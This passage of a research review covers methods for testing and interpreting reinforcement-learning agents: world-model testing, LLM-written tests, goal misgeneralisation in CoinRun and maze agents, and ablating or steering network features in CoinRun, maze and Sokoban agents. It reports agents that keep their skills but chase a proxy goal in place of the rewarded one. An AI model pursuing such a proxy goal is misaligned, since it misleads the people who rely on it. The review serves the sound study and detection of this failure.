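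*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model for this purpose. The model learns from the training records to predict what the agent will see and do, when an episode will end and whether it will end in failure. For each proposed starting situation, DreamTest uses the model to simulate several episodes and averages their predicted chances of failure. It then tests the most promising candidates in the real simulator. With the same number of real tests, it found 29% more new failures than the best earlier combination on a parking task, 22% more with a simulated humanoid and 79% more on a driving task.

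Xu and colleagues also found that training records can be out of date. When they reran 4,547 parking situations with the finished agent, 71 recorded failures had become successes and 20 successes had become failures, so the failure rate dropped from 2.6% to 1.4%. A researcher who relied on the old records to describe the finished agent would have tried to explain mistakes it no longer made.

World models may be less useful for testing Atari agents. The models of Pong described earlier sometimes lost the ball, and a model with this fault could miss important failures. Atari games also run quickly. At JAXtari's speed of a million steps per second, ten trials of 40 steps from each state would test about 2,500 states per second, excluding the agent's network time. *DreamTest* is aimed at simulators in which a single test can take tens of seconds.

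Language models can propose changes that a search over existing variables would not include. In Gross, Mazouni and colleagues' *Gimitest* (2026), GPT-4 reads the source code of Cartpole, a game about balancing a pole on a moving cart. It identifies quantities such as gravity, the cart's mass and the pole's length, and writes tests that change them. The tool then runs these tests on a trained agent. *AED* (2025) and *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) use language models to look for weaknesses in driving systems.

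Testers could try the same approach on JAXtari, where each game's rules are in readable code. A language model might suggest moving Kangaroo's ladders or making Breakout's ball curve, but it would still need a way to judge the result. With stronger gravity, for example, the pole in Cartpole might be impossible for any agent to balance. Gross and colleagues suggest using metamorphic relations in such cases. One such relation is that an agent landing a spacecraft should use more thrust if gravity increases. A tester could check this without knowing the best way to land.

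## CoinRun, mazes and Sokoban: changing the network as well as the game

Behavioural tests can show that an agent relies on something in a game, but not how its network represents it. Some researchers have therefore edited trained networks as well as games, using three games with computer-generated levels: CoinRun, where a character runs and jumps towards a coin; a maze where a mouse looks for cheese; and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. In each game they found activations, the numbers a network computes on the way from picture to action, that match something a person would recognise, such as a buzzsaw, the cheese or a planned push. Changing these activations changed what the agent did. But in CoinRun and the maze, the edits had less effect than the equivalent change to the game, which suggests that the networks had other ways of detecting the same objects.

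### The coin that moved

A CoinRun character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies, buzzsaws and lava. Collecting the coin earns 10 points and ends the episode, and nothing else earns points. In the standard game, the coin is always at the far right, next to a wall. Going to the coin and going right therefore earn the same reward in every training level, however much the layouts vary.

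In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to a random place within reach. The agents still dodged the hazards but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Agents trained with different seeds did the same.

The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In a changed game, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. The researchers contrast this with a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck, as the Amidar agent did when it stood still on a repainted board. Unlike in Kangaroo, the reward in CoinRun was not the cause, because only the coin earned points.

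The share of coins collected can hide the problem, because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent that ignored the coin. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues similarly calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than this baseline predicted, so the agents may not have been completely indifferent to it.

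A little variety in training made a large difference. When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of training levels, far fewer agents ran past it in the test, and larger shares helped more. The incentive to change was tiny. If an agent that ignores the coin misses it in about 45% of the varied levels, as the 2023 baseline did, it loses only

0.02 × 0.45 ≈ 0.9%

of its total reward. The variation did not have to cover the whole level either. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere.

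In the maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese in the top right corner, and the agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training helped, but agents still used location as a cue unless the region was quite large.

### What was the agent heading for?

An agent that runs to the end of a level might be heading for the wall there, or it might just be running to the right. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to find out which. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time.

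The value estimate responded to a different cue than the policy did, although the two shared most of their network. It peaked when the agent was just in front of the wall, then fell as the agent passed through. In 950 images from different stages of the levels, adding or removing the coin did not significantly change the estimate. A saliency map of the value estimate highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin, so using that map to explain the agent's movements would have identified the wrong destination.

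To define goal misgeneralisation formally, the researchers ask which of two models better explains an agent's path τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Two models each assign a probability to the agent's behaviour. The first averages over possible goals R, weighted by their prior plausibility η(R). The second averages over "devices" d, which are simple rules that link each observation to an action. If the agent earns little reward but its behaviour is more probable under the first model, it is pursuing the wrong goal. On a small grid, a path to the goal's former location was millions of times more probable under the first model. The second model fitted better when the path wandered at random until it met a memorised route.

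Hand-written rules produced those paths, and the calculation becomes impractical in larger games. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a simpler check, measuring the suspected goal directly in a game called Keys and Chests. The agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In Langosco and colleagues' version, agents trained where keys were scarce went out of their way to collect every key when keys were plentiful. In the 2025 tests, no more than three chests were within reach, so an agent carrying more than three keys had collected some it could not use. A confused agent would be unlikely to collect that many.

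### Does the network detect the coin?

An agent may run past a coin because its network does not represent the coin, or because its policy does not use that representation. Moving the coin cannot distinguish these cases. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs of the first. They let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. With methods that used the network's internal state to decide when to ask, agents asked only after they had made mistakes. The internal state apparently did not represent the coin at all.

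Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, had found a feature that responded strongly to coins in another CoinRun agent. They looked for features in the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which scan the picture for local patterns. Each layer has several channels, and each channel is a grid of activations that roughly follows the layout of the screen. The search had three steps:

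1. **Measure each activation's contribution to the value estimate.** If A is the layer's activations and F is the calculation that turns them into a value, the contributions are A × ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA) dα, multiplied activation by activation.
2. **Group the channels.** A method called non-negative matrix factorisation reduces the contributions to a few combinations of channels.
3. **Label each combination.** The researchers looked at the parts of game pictures where it was strongest.

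The integral in the first step averages the slope as the activations rise from zero to their actual level. Suppose the value rises by 2 for each unit of an activation up to 1, then stays flat. If the activation is 3, the slope there is 0, so the activation would seem not to matter if we used an ordinary gradient. The average slope from 0 to 3 is 2/3, so the integral method gives 3 × 2/3 = 2, which is what the activation added to the value.

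The combinations matched coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left, and enemies or the agent moving right. At one point, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network detected a coin where there was only a yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall.

This does not show that the agent would have followed a moved coin. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, and the researchers point out that a network can divide the credit between them in many ways. If the value should rise by 2 percentage points at the end of a level, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Either way, its estimates would be the same in every training level. The agent also differed from Langosco and colleagues' agents in its network and its version of CoinRun, and it trained for ten times as long,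 so the agents may have learned different things.

### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

Hilton and colleagues tested their labels for buzzsaws and left-moving enemies by removing each feature from the network. If v is the combination of channels that makes up the feature, they multiplied the weights of the next layer by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

where I is the identity matrix. This removes the part of the activations that lies along v and leaves the rest. With two channels holding 3 and 1, and a feature that uses only the first, the next layer would receive 0 and 1.

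If the labels were right, each edited agent should run into the chosen hazard more often and otherwise play as before. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, grouped by what the agent hit.

| Agent and game | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
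| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The edits were well targeted. The rise in collisions with right-moving enemies in the third row may not be a side effect, because enemies can turn round.

The last row shows how often the agent hit a buzzsaw when the network was unchanged but the game made buzzsaws invisible. This added about 31.8 percentage points to the failure rate, while removing the feature from the network added 12.4, or 39% as much. By repeating the network edit, the researchers could raise this share to about 50% without damaging other abilities. They concluded that the network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Without the test with invisible buzzsaws, the 34-fold rise in collisions after removing the feature could easily have been mistaken for near-total blindness to them.

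The method may work less well on agents trained in a single unchanging game. Hilton and colleagues trained further agents on 100 to 100,000 CoinRun levels, and two researchers judged how many of each network's features made sense. On average, they could interpret about 20% of the features after training on 100 levels and 84% after 100,000. The agents trained on 100 levels completed fewer than two-thirds of new levels, and one seemed to have memorised how many steps remained until the end of each level. The judgements were subjective, and the researchers could sometimes guess which agent they were looking at. Hilton and colleagues call the link between varied training and interpretable features "highly unproven".

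### Redirecting the mouse

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right five-by-five squares. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes with the cheese elsewhere. In each maze, the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner split at a square they call the decision square.

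The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so the agent's choice depended on the layout rather than always being the corner. A statistical model given three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese. One was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, which helped predict the outcome even after accounting for path length. A perfect player would consider only the path, since the mouse cannot walk through walls.

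One layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid. The researchers looked at pictures of the activations and picked out 11 channels that were active near the cheese. They then replaced these channels' activations with activations from a different maze. If the channels encode only the cheese's position, this should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes.

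In 200 mazes, the swap changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place and 11% of the time when it was in the same place. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry other information. The contrast was weaker across all free squares in 30 mazes, where the swap changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the second maze had its cheese in a random place and 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. The contrast is larger at the decision square partly because the cheese's position matters most there.

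The researchers then wrote in a location of their own. They set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the point of the grid that corresponds to the chosen square, and left the other 32,767 in the layer alone. The mouse often went towards the chosen area and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect over many squares, they took the cheese away and calculated

P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₜ)^(1/t)

where π₁ to πₜ are the probabilities of each correct move on the shortest path to the chosen square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

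P is a typical probability per step, not a success rate. At P = 0.647, the mouse has only a 0.647¹⁰ ≈ 1.3% chance of following a ten-step path without a detour or pause. It may still arrive by a less direct route, which P does not include. The mouse was easier to redirect to squares near its usual path to the top right corner. Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit, so the 11 channels cannot be the only part of the network that tracks the cheese.

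### Reading a plan from a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box in the wrong corner can make the level impossible. Good play seems to require thinking ahead, but the agent in these studies has no separate model of the game for doing so. Its network, called DRC, has three layers with memory and runs through them three times before each move; each run is called a tick. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that letting the agent wait six steps before its first move raised its success rate by 4.7%. That could be a sign of planning, or the extra time could help some complicated set of reflexes.

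In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the agent's plan in its network's activations. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict something from those activations. For each square of the board, one kind of probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Either kind could also predict that the push or step would never happen.

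A probe has a list of weights w_k for each of its five possible answers. For a square with activations g, it calculates a score

l_k = w_k · g

for every answer and picks the highest. Each square has 32 activations per layer, so the probe has 5 × 32 = 160 weights, too few to solve a Sokoban level on its own. Probes that read the activations did far better than probes that read the board directly. The information was also local, since letting a probe see the neighbouring squares' activations hardly helped.

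The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when the first version of a route ran into an obstacle. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the predictions became more accurate over the 15 extra ticks. There is no reason to expect a fixed reflex to produce better predictions of distant moves while the board stayed the same.

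The agent also seems to create such pauses for itself. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowers its score by 0.1 points. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level, and making the agent wait six steps beforehand removed about 75% of the early ones. When the researchers replaced circles with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels, so the benefit usually came from the extra time rather than the movement.

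### Writing in a different plan

To test whether the agent acts on its plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent can take either route to the area with the boxes. In the Box-Shortcut levels, it can push a box along either route to a target. The agent normally takes the short route in both types of level. The researchers made 25 levels of each type, then rotated and reflected them to get 200.

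They edited the network by adding a probe's weights to the activations of a square:

g′ = g + w_k

They added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to one square at the start of the long route. They left the rest of the long route unedited, so the agent had to complete it without help. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of similar size. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

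| Layer | Agent-Shortcut, probe | Agent-Shortcut, random | Box-Shortcut, probe | Box-Shortcut, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random edits made the agent take the long route in about 30% of Agent-Shortcut levels, with wide variation between sets of random weights. Disturbing the short route was evidently sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it. The third layer's Box-Shortcut result is the hardest to explain as disturbance alone, because random edits there almost never worked.

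The levels also help to distinguish a new plan from a change to only the next move. In the researchers' examples, the probe showed the agent's predicted path switching to the long route within four steps, including on squares the researchers had not edited. Even so, an agent that reacts well without planning might continue along the long route once it had been blocked from the short one and turned in the right direction. A stricter test would use a long route with several plausible wrong turns.

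### Decodable but barely used

Taufeeque and colleagues tried similar edits on hard levels from a standard collection instead of specially built ones. They trained probes for the next box and the next target as well as for directions. The F1 scores measure how well each probe predicted the agent's behaviour. They tried to make the agent do three different things in each of 8,000 situations.

| What the probe predicts | F1 | Edits that worked (%) | At least one of three worked (%) |
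|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The probe for the next box predicted behaviour fairly well, but edits based on it almost never worked. A probe can predict well from activations that merely accompany the ones the network uses, just as the lamp accompanied the ball.

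The researchers added the last column because the agent often seemed to refuse a push that would get a box stuck. The agent may do this, but the column is weak evidence for it. If each edit had an independent 49.3% chance of working, at least one of three edits would work 87% of the time, even if the agent never refused a push.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then found that many of the network's channels could be interpreted without a probe. For example, one channel might be active on every square from which a box will move right. They labelled 59 of the 96 channels as parts of the plan. By editing these channels directly, they could redirect the agent's own movement in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% using the probe. The network did use information about where the agent would walk, and the earlier attempt had failed partly because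 the probe mixed this information with unrelated signals.

They also worked out how the plan grows. The weights between channels copy activity from one square to the next along the direction of movement, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls add negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked route and erases it. If two routes cross the same square in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The researchers tested this suppression on a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route soon faded, but both stayed active when the researchers removed the connections between the two directions.

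This account partly resolves a disagreement over whether the agent searches. Bush and colleagues saw a resemblance to a search that starts from both ends at once. The 2024 study had tentatively concluded that the network does not generate several plans, estimate the value of each and choose the best. In the later account, the network can represent competing routes, but it tends to settle on whichever connects a box to a target first. This is usually the shorter route, although the network does not compare their lengths.

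The detailed analysis covers one trained network, although the researchers found the same kinds of channels and connections in four others. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) extends the probing method to larger Sokoban networks with one, two, four or eight layers, to compare how their plans develop from step to step. Such comparisons could show whether a network's design affects how it plans.

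### What each kind of edit can prove

Changing the game can show that an agent depends on something in the picture, but can't show where in the network that dependence arises. Editing the network can, though it may create activations that never occur in play. Mini and colleagues chose the value +5.5 by trying different sizes on one maze, and they were surprised that some of their edits worked, since nothing in training had prepared the network for them. Taufeeque and colleagues found that strong edits could make their agent act at random. An edit that produces odd behaviour may have pushed the network outside its normal range, so the behaviour is weak evidence of how the network usually works.

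Researchers have several ways to reduce this risk. If they swap in activations from another maze, each channel's values are ones the network really produces, although 11 channels from one maze and 117 from another may still form a combination that never occurs. In the 2025 Sokoban study, researchers erased only what a channel had stored from earlier steps and let the network recalculate the rest from a single observation. Erasing the 59 plan channels this way lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Because erasing more channels might do more damage whatever they contain, the researchers also tried 37 randomly chosen plan channels, and the share still fell by 41.3%.

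A network edit that has no effect is also hard to interpret. The network may not use the feature, or may have a second way of detecting it, as with buzzsaws. The edit may also have missed the activations that matter, as with the Sokoban probe. Editing the game causes fewer of these problems, because making a buzzsaw invisible hides it from every part of the network.

Edits to the game and to the network are most informative when they should have the same effect. Mini and colleagues calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between a layer's activations with and without cheese in the maze. If this vector captures how the network represents the cheese, subtracting it should have the same effect as hiding the cheese. The mouse behaved almost identically under both edits in two of their examples, but not in a third. Adding the vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more.

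The same approach could show whether a CoinRun agent's coin feature guides its movements. A researcher could take an agent that learned to go to the coin by training with some randomly placed coins, and compare its play when the feature is removed with its play when the coin is invisible. If the agent ran past the coin equally often in both cases and still avoided the hazards, the feature would be the main way the network finds the coin. If it still went to the coin with the feature removed, the network would have another way of finding it.
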